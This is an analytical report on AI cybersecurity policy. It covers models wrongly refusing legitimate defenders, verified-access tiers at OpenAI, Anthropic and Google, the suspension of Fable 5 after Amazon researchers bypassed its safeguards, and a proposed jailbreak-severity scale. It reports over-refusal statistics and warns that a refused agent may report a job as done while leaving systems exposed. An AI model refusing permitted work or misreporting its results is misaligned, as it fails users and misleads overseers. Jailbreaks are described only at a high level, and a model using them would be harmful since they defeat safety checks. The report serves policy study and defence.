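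A request's wording is a poor guide to what someone will do with the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix the code or from someone planning to attack it. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that even a refusal can be a sign that a flaw exists.

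### What refusals cost defenders

The most detailed evidence on mistaken refusals comes from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that defenders made to AI models. The exercise was sanctioned, so in principle none of the requests deserved a refusal. The models refused 291 of them, or 12.2%, a count that includes vague, unhelpful answers.

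Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rate also depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But when Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from suspicious words and claims of authorisation alone, they did little better than chance. Predictions based on the meaning of the whole request were much more accurate. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, not just in keywords, and defenders have to write such requests because their work involves attacks.

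Saying that the work was authorised made the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by saying the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. Part of the gap may arise because people mention permission more often when they ask for something risky. The researchers therefore rewrote the refused requests to remove the mention of permission, and the refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of this fall may be due to chance, since a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time.

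Campbell and colleagues also highlight a refusal rate of 50% for requests that contained both a suspicious word and a claim of authorisation. This is weak evidence, because their other percentages imply only about ten such requests.

All three models date from 2024, and the study did not cover the classifiers that companies now use, so the rates are weak evidence of how often Fable 5.2 or Astra blocks defenders. Recent complaints suggest the problem persists, but they can't show how common it is.

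A product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) recounts that Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the repair. Fixing a known flaw is benign under Anthropic's own categories, so this block was a mistake. The engineer also wants to check whether published exploits could be adapted to work against the product. Anthropic blocks that intentionally, because adapting an exploit is exploit development, even when the target belongs to the person asking.

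In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), security researcher Matt Suiche said that just asking Fable for secure code led to a downgrade to the weaker model. Secure coding is also on Anthropic's benign list. Suiche thought the filter was matching keywords, but an outsider can't easily distinguish a keyword filter from one with a wide safety margin.

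Professional exploit writers complain instead that the safeguards are designed to block their work. Antipov (2026), in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, summarises a July TechCrunch report in which Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, argues that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. This is true of flaws like the FreeBSD overflow, but for many others, an input that triggers the flaw is enough.

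Researchers told TechCrunch that the same request might get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, says the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM.

Some security researchers would use local models even if cloud models refused fewer requests. Staff at Crowdfense, a company that buys zero-day exploits, mostly use leading cloud models to work out how programs function, but they prefer to find and exploit flaws with models on their own machines so that valuable secrets don't leave the company.

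A refusal can do the most damage during an attack, when defenders have little time to rephrase a question or apply for special access. In summer 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face said it had to look elsewhere for help because models refused legitimate security requests. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to plan for those refusals. The problem may be even worse for software agents. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent whose request is refused may leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

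Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their safeguards block some honest work. Anthropic says it knew Fable 5's false alarms would frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Both companies promise more accurate classifiers and wider access for defenders they have checked, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* presents better classifiers as a way to widen that access. Blocks fell sharply with Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, which suggests that Anthropic has made progress, at least for people who want to find and fix flaws.

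Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, goes further and wants companies to make advanced cybersecurity abilities widely available in closed models, watch for abuse and respond quickly. He argues that attackers are unlikely to rely on services where dedicated teams monitor and block them. But attackers stay away partly because of the blocking, and closing an account after it has received a zero-day exploit does not take the exploit back. Monitoring is a better substitute for refusals when an attack needs the model's help at many stages, because the company then has time to step in.

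Campbell and colleagues want models to take a user's authorisation into account. An attacker can type the same claim of authorisation as a legitimate user, so the company has to check identity and permission outside the conversation.

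## Access to exploit-writing models for verified users

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now run programmes that give users more help after checking their identity and what they have permission to test. Applicants must also describe their work and accept stricter security rules. Once approved, they get answers to requests that the company's models would refuse from the general public. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

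### From chosen partners to open applications

OpenAI launched its first programme of this kind, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals. OpenAI also offered more permissive models to some researchers and security teams, by invitation only.

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to help these groups look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. It wanted defenders to have time to fix those flaws before attackers got similar models.

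A week later, OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered those in its highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

OpenAI chose users mainly by whether it could verify them, while Anthropic chose them by how much harm an attack on their software would do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of the roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

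Anthropic could pick a few hundred Glasswing members by hand, but it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need access to the best tools. On 6 October it opened applications for an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which includes its Mythos models in all three tiers. Glasswing's members are moving to the highest tier.

Glasswing's head start was short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months later, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic now say attackers have comparable models.

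### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the tiers differed in May with an example based on CVE-2025-55182, the React flaw also known as React2Shell. The user first asks for a documented exploit, then asks the model to test it on a live server by running a harmless command that identifies the operating system.

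| Access | Request to write the exploit | Request to test it on a live server |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, default | Refuses, and offers a scanner for vulnerable versions or rules for spotting attacks | Not shown |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Builds a vulnerable test server and an exploit that works on it | Refuses, and offers to help check systems the user owns |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Not shown | Writes code to attack the live server, but reports running it only on the local test server |

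In the last answer, GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on the live address but reported breaking into the local server. The live address was a placeholder, so there may have been nothing else to attack. The example shows that the model will prepare a live attack for an approved user, but not whether it would carry one out.

The three levels match differences in what defenders need. For most people who run React, the default model's scanner would be enough, because the flaw has had a patch since December 2025 and they mainly need to know whether they have installed it. A local demonstration is more useful to someone who has to test a fix or a detection rule. Only a server's owner, or someone the owner has hired, has a good reason to attack that server.

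OpenAI's tiers match differences in risk less well. A user with the middle level of access receives a working exploit and could probably use it against a stranger's server without much more help from the model. The default model's refusal also prevented very little, because a working exploit had been public for five months. The tiers depend on the user and the task, but in this example they don't account for how little the model would add to what attackers already have.

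### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak, and since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with looser safeguards, for work such as reviewing code, studying malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for cybersecurity. It covers vulnerability research, exploit validation and authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems.

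When OpenAI introduced the tiers, it measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as chaining exploits, getting past a login or gaining administrator rights.

| Model | Access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

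Out of 1,000 such requests, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete 15 for an ordinary user and 20 for a Blue user. Blue removes the outer safeguards that screen requests, but the model itself still refuses requests such as OpenAI's example of attacking a production system that real customers use. To raise the completion rate from 2% to 95%, OpenAI had to train a different model.

The first two rows differ little because the model itself refuses most of the requests that the outer safeguards would block, so the small difference isn't evidence that those safeguards are weak. The test also consists of work that OpenAI mostly reserves for Red, so it doesn't measure how useful Blue is for other work. Even Red users had trouble at first, and security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing them.

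These percentages measure how willing a model is to help, not whether its help works. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym but did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because some of its reports were too short. Sol also did best on ExploitBench's V8 flaws under the standard step limit, though its lead shrank when OpenAI doubled that limit. Sol evidently writes exploits in some contained tests, so its 2.0% completion rate is a poor measure of its skill at writing them.

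In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a tool that reads a browser's stored cookies while avoiding the prompts that protect them. Cookies can keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use such a tool to take over their accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the most permissive model, provided it, and the other models refused, including GPT-5.5-Cyber. In May, OpenAI had listed credential theft among the activities that its safeguards would still block for approved users. A penetration tester with permission might need this tool, but the same code would be just as useful to a thief.

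GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, makes decisions about access more consequential because it is much more capable than earlier models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools. On ExploitGym it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also showed that 30 known issues were more severe than previously reported, the kind of result that best justifies writing exploits.

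OpenAI rates the new model's cybersecurity abilities as Critical on its own risk scale, one level above the previous model's. At first, only selected Red customers with separate approval can use it.

OpenAI has restricted individuals' access as its models have improved. In August, it offered both tiers to approved individuals as well as organisations. It now accepts applications for Red only from organisations, though a few individuals may have access as exceptions. Blue still reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest flagship, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. An independent researcher without Red therefore can't get looser safeguards on the best general model.

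### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work". Security professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, assessing and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, building attack tools, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
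| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of genuine testing work, such as certifications, an accreditation or a credited CVE | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
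| Security conditions | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, access keys replaced weekly, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Red Team conditions plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A phishing-resistant version, such as a physical security key, prevents users from giving that proof to a fake website. Anthropic will require this for Defense Access too from 15 December.

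Red Team Access is the lowest access level that includes exploit development, so individuals can't get help with that. They can get help validating a vulnerability, but Anthropic doesn't say exactly where validation ends. Writing an input that triggers the flaw would probably count as validation, but writing a new exploit to find out how severe the flaw is probably wouldn't.

If so, independent maintainers miss out in the cases where an exploit would help them most. With the FreeBSD overflow, for instance, only an exploit attempt showed that the expected defence was missing. A small volunteer project could apply as an organisation, but it would struggle to provide background checks and company devices.

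Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks. It presumably means attacks on other people's systems, but its list makes no exception for testing a crash like OpenBSD's on one's own computer.

Approval covers work on a user's own systems and independent research, such as looking for flaws that a company pays outsiders to report. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients has to apply again for each service. Its staff must run the model and review the results, and clients never see the model's raw output.

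Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. An exploit can be circulating before even the faster decision arrives, as happened with React2Shell, so a team that waits for an emergency to apply will probably be too late. However, applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while Anthropic reviews the rest of their application.

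### Google's Fairwind Program

In July, Google reserved its first restricted cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind (2026) promised to widen access over time, but TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that the company had published no selection criteria.

The Fairwind Program followed on 2 September, with a newer model and more than 650 partners worldwide. According to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026), Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology. Partners use the model through CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws, verifies them and writes patches.

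Google now publishes more of its conditions for access. It checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct and requires phishing-resistant login. Only internal security teams may use the model, and their employer must track their use of it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* permits authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis. Threat simulation could well involve exploits, but Google does not name exploit development as a permitted task.

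### Sharing the results instead of the model

A company can also help defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Its Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested patches, but the customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit through the scan.

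Open-source projects can get similar scans for free through OSS Scanner, which Anthropic (2026) launched on 8 October. However, the findings can create work for maintainers, as curl's experience showed.

In principle, a provider could also write an exploit, run it on its own machines and tell the maintainer only whether it worked. The maintainer would learn more about the flaw's severity without the code ever leaving the provider, but would have to trust the provider's test.

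Anthropic's report on the serious curl flaw came with a test environment, so the maintainers could check the result without access to an exploit-writing model. This works well for a few serious flaws, but it takes skilled staff, who are already in short supply.

### Identity and permission

Verifying a user's identity doesn't prove that they have permission to attack a given system. OpenAI's approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams, whose job is to attack their own organisation's systems, to confirm that someone in authority approves each test in advance. Both rules depend heavily on the user's honesty. In OpenAI's React2Shell example, GPT-5.5-Cyber's published answer includes no question about who owns the target.

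Outside testing firms are a harder case because they attack other people's systems for a living. A well-established firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with one piece of evidence, such as an accreditation or a recent CVE credit. Anthropic does not list advance permission for each test as required evidence, but these firms do need the separate approval for client work.

Permission is even less helpful when anyone can download the software. A researcher or a criminal can legally test an exploit against a copy of NGINX on their own laptop without anyone's consent, and the exploit might then work on some of the millions of servers that belong to other people. An identity check can at best show whether someone has a record of responsible work and make them easier to find if they misuse the code.

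Access tiers for verified users are easier to defend when the provider can see what those users do, because it can then connect suspicious requests to a verified person or company. Anonymous access lacks this advantage. Anthropic, for example, requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for abuse, except for organisations that were already exempt from data retention. OpenAI warned in April that it might have less insight into customers who keep no records with it or who reach its models through another company's platform.

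OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should reduce the risk that the model moves from an approved target to someone else's server, but it offers little protection if the researcher lies about which targets are approved.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest users

A criminal who can't pass an identity check may try to take over the account of someone who has passed one. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, and it disables passwords and text-message codes on their accounts. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. Organisations can connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on an approved list.

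These measures make theft much harder, but they don't stop a dishonest employee with a valid key. Background checks and user limits address that risk, and the limits matter because even rare misuse adds up. If 200 organisations each filled all 75 of their Red Team places, 15,000 people would have access to exploit development. If one in 5,000 misused it or lost control of an account each year, three people a year could put exploits in the wrong hands.

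Three cases might be acceptable if the other 14,997 people used their access to fix serious flaws. They would be much harder to justify if most of those people only needed help with incident response, which Defense Access already covers. Anthropic advises organisations to give Red Team Access only to people who do offensive work, and to leave the rest of their security staff on the lower tier.

Thieves might also steal finished exploits directly from a user's computer, without using the account. Anthropic's rules on company devices and outbound network traffic reduce this danger. But approved users still have to protect every working exploit they store, so even honest organisations have a reason not to write exploits they don't need.

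### Who gets left out

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic normally gives individuals access for exploit development, however good their record. Anthropic's rules also make access difficult for new businesses. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a recent CVE credit must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

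Some researchers could get round this by setting up a company, finding a vulnerability with ordinary tools and having the CVE record credit the company. That would meet Anthropic's requirement for evidence of testing work, although Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval and the security conditions would still apply. The requirement is a reasonable test of skill but a less reasonable test of honesty, since a criminal could also find and report a flaw.

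Both companies have put money and staff into reaching smaller defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes a pilot that combines access with training for state, local and tribal governments in the US. This probably helps a small water company more than permission to write exploits would, because the company mostly needs to find out what systems it runs and install patches. Credits don't help a skilled independent researcher who isn't eligible for access.

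Defenders outside the US also can't be sure of keeping access. Glasswing's June expansion included organisations from more than 15 countries, and Google has Fairwind partners worldwide. But according to Cyber Security News, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models in June, and the government at first let only certain US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Hospitals in other countries had to wait for access, even if they ran the same vulnerable software as American ones.

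Some people these programmes reject will use open-weight models instead, where the companies can't see any misuse. The case for excluding someone is therefore strongest when they ask for something open models can't yet do.

### Who should decide

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly through their staff, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete for access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so their decisions about access can affect businesses that are both their customers and their rivals. For example, AISLE's system does much the same job as Claude Security.

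OpenAI has said that it would not be right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants to rely on clear, objective criteria and to automate the checks over time. This approach suits Daybreak Blue, where access depends mostly on identity and account security. It is less convincing for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI has given to selected customers. OpenAI also considers, as one factor for Daybreak applicants, how much they could strengthen the wider security community, and two fair-minded reviewers could easily disagree about that.

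Anthropic publishes what each type of applicant must provide, which makes its decisions more predictable. It also accepts outside evidence, such as professional accreditations, so part of the judgement rests with bodies that don't sell AI models. But it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A company that has built its security work around Claude could find that decision hard to challenge.

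Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access. Officials may know far more than an AI company about who is responsible for a power grid or an interbank payment system. But they also have interests that some applicants, particularly those from other countries, don't share, and governments use exploits for spying as well as defence.

Saxe's proposal to rely on monitoring would leave far fewer decisions to gatekeepers. The current programmes both vet and monitor users, which seems safer for zero-day exploits. Vetting is harder to justify for a flaw like React2Shell, for which anyone could already find an exploit.

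In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might be the best long-term home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also set common rules for access and hear appeals from people the companies reject. Researchers would then need to prove their record only once, rather than to each company. The body would need technical staff who can distinguish real testing teams from fake ones with convincing websites, and AI companies would have to agree to follow its decisions even when the applicant is a competitor.

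## The Fable 5 suspension and how to grade a safeguard failure

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government decided who could use Anthropic's newest models. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and officials treated the failure as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor. They had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic has since proposed a scale.

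### From release to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing the model that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

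According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on 12 June to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed shortly after 5 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

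The order's legal basis was new and open to challenge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated using a model over the internet as an export, although Commerce had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

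People on each side blame the other for the shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call contained no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Amazon has said publicly only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private.

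The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes worries that an organisation linked to China had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The severity of the government's response is therefore a poor guide to how serious the jailbreak was.

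### How bad was the failure?

Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model. On this evidence, the uplift from Fable 5 was close to zero.

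The company had played down the code at first. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* reports that Anthropic maintained its safeguards had prevented the researchers from getting working exploit code. Both accounts could be true if the demonstration stopped short of a breach. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, described test scripts that someone could develop into proof-of-concept code, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Proof-of-concept code can mean just an input that triggers the vulnerability, so her description doesn't settle whether the researchers got a working exploit.

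Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders ask. She is an outside expert, though she got the report from Anthropic. Fox Business describes a far worse failure, in which the workaround unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, but gives no example of such output.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this particular output was harmless, but much weaker evidence that the safeguard was sound. Haiku 4.5 has no exceptional hacking ability to restrict, whereas only safeguards keep the public from using the full hacking ability of Fable 5, which is as capable as Mythos 5. A technique that gets a mild request past those safeguards might also work for a dangerous one.

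Anthropic answers that the Amazon technique reached only into the safety margin, where its classifiers block requests that are probably harmless. This is convincing for the bug finding but less so for the exploit demonstration, because Anthropic itself lists exploit development as a high-risk use.

Trying the same technique on more harmful requests would settle the matter. If it succeeded on 60 of 100 requests from the safety margin but on none of 100 requests for difficult exploits, the failure would be narrow. If it succeeded on 50 of the difficult requests, the output in the Amazon report would have been harmless only because of what the researchers happened to ask for.

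Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos and that government testers at CAISI judged both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic gives no success rates of this kind. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) cites a less reassuring result from Fable 5's own documentation, in which the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. This shows that skilled testers could get further than one mild request, but not what Amazon's technique could have done, because the two techniques were different.

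### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier against the reported technique. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

The change also causes more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but even a small increase affects a lot of people. If programmers sent Fable 5 a million routine requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of them, 5,000 more requests a day would go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Even before the change, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reported that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

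If Anthropic is right that eight other models would do the same work, blocking it on Fable 5 barely hinders attackers, and nearly all the inconvenience falls on honest programmers. The classifier is easier to justify if the critics are right that the technique might have produced more harmful output.

If the Amazon researchers were working from source code, they could now get most of what they extracted in June without a jailbreak, because Opus 5, and later Fable 5.1, let everyone search source code for flaws. They would still need a jailbreak to get the exploit code.

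Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no company can provide. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published in June by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Companies and governments will keep finding failures, and they need a way to tell which ones justify taking a model offline.

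### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
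| Breadth: how many targets or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort turns a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

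Capability gain measures how much hacking skill a jailbreak gives an attacker, and ease of weaponisation measures how little skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that produced expert exploits only after weeks of careful prompting would score high on capability gain but low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 flaws and 5 are real, an attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones.

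The four scores add up to a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

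The tutorial example shows why scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. The prompt that produced it could be public, work on the first try and apply to many targets, so it could score high on the other three axes. Adding those scores would give an alarming total for something any beginner can look up.

The total sets a minimum level, which evaluators can raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a weakness that will take a long time to fix, a jailbreak that combines with other unfixed ones to create a materially greater risk, and a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

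By Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero and rate CJS-0. Scoring would then stop before anyone assessed breadth, the axis most likely to show whether the technique also worked on more harmful requests. Evaluators could avoid this by trying a technique on harder tasks before giving it a zero. Otherwise, a serious jailbreak could get the lowest grade because the researcher responsibly demonstrated it on something harmless.

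### One flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a logging component that a vast number of Java programs use. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on affected servers. In Anthropic's hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify the flaw.

Two of the examples take place in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. The attacker gains something nobody else has, so the capability gain is high and the other axes count too. A technique that revealed only this flaw would score zero for breadth, which could lower the total score. Evaluators could then use their discretion to raise it, because Log4Shell was the type of flaw Anthropic has in mind, a new and critical one in widely used software.

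In the third example, a present-day model identifies the same flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability and rates CJS-0. The model's output is the same in each example, and only the other available tools have improved.

The baseline can move later for exploits than for finding flaws. After F5 announced the NGINX overflow, a model that only found it gave attackers nothing new. But depthfirst's public exploit relied on fixed memory addresses, so a jailbroken model that defeated address randomisation would still have given them something new until someone else published a way to do it. An evaluator who asked only whether the flaw was public would have scored that safeguard failure too low.

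A zero also doesn't measure how much damage an attack would do. A server that still runs the old Java component is as easy to take over as it was in 2021.

### Many small gains

Because the baseline moves, a series of small gains can go unnoticed. Suppose an exploit takes an attacker 100 hours with public tools. Each month, a jailbreak of a new model cuts the current time by a tenth, and public tools catch up a month later. After a year, the exploit takes about 28 hours, but none of the jailbreaks gets a high score for capability gain because each saved only a tenth of the work.

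The scale measures each jailbreak correctly in this example, since each adds little to what attackers already have. But a government would learn almost nothing from twelve low scores about how much AI has helped attackers over the year. Grading every jailbreak a second time, against the tools available on a fixed date, would show how much help they added in total.

Small gains can also add up across jailbreaks that are open at the same time. One might help an attacker find a flaw, another might help exploit it, and a third might come from a different company's model. Evaluators can raise a level for such combinations, but only if they know about all the parts. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) notes that many reporting programmes bind researchers to secrecy, and that it is often unclear whether researchers who report a jailbreak to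 one company may tell another. By contrast, Anthropic's reporting channel for hacking jailbreaks requires no secrecy agreement and lets researchers inform other affected companies, though it pays nothing.

### Who sets the baseline

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* described the choice of baseline as an open question, and Anthropic's draft only partly answers it. The draft compares a jailbreak with tools attackers can already use, including scanners, public exploit collections and comparable public AI models. Another company's model should count only for what it gives ordinary users, because a safeguard failure in one model isn't excused by the fact that another model can also be jailbroken. In its first statement, Anthropic said other models had found the Amazon report's vulnerabilities without a bypass. In its later account,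 it didn't say whether they had also produced the exploit demonstration without one.

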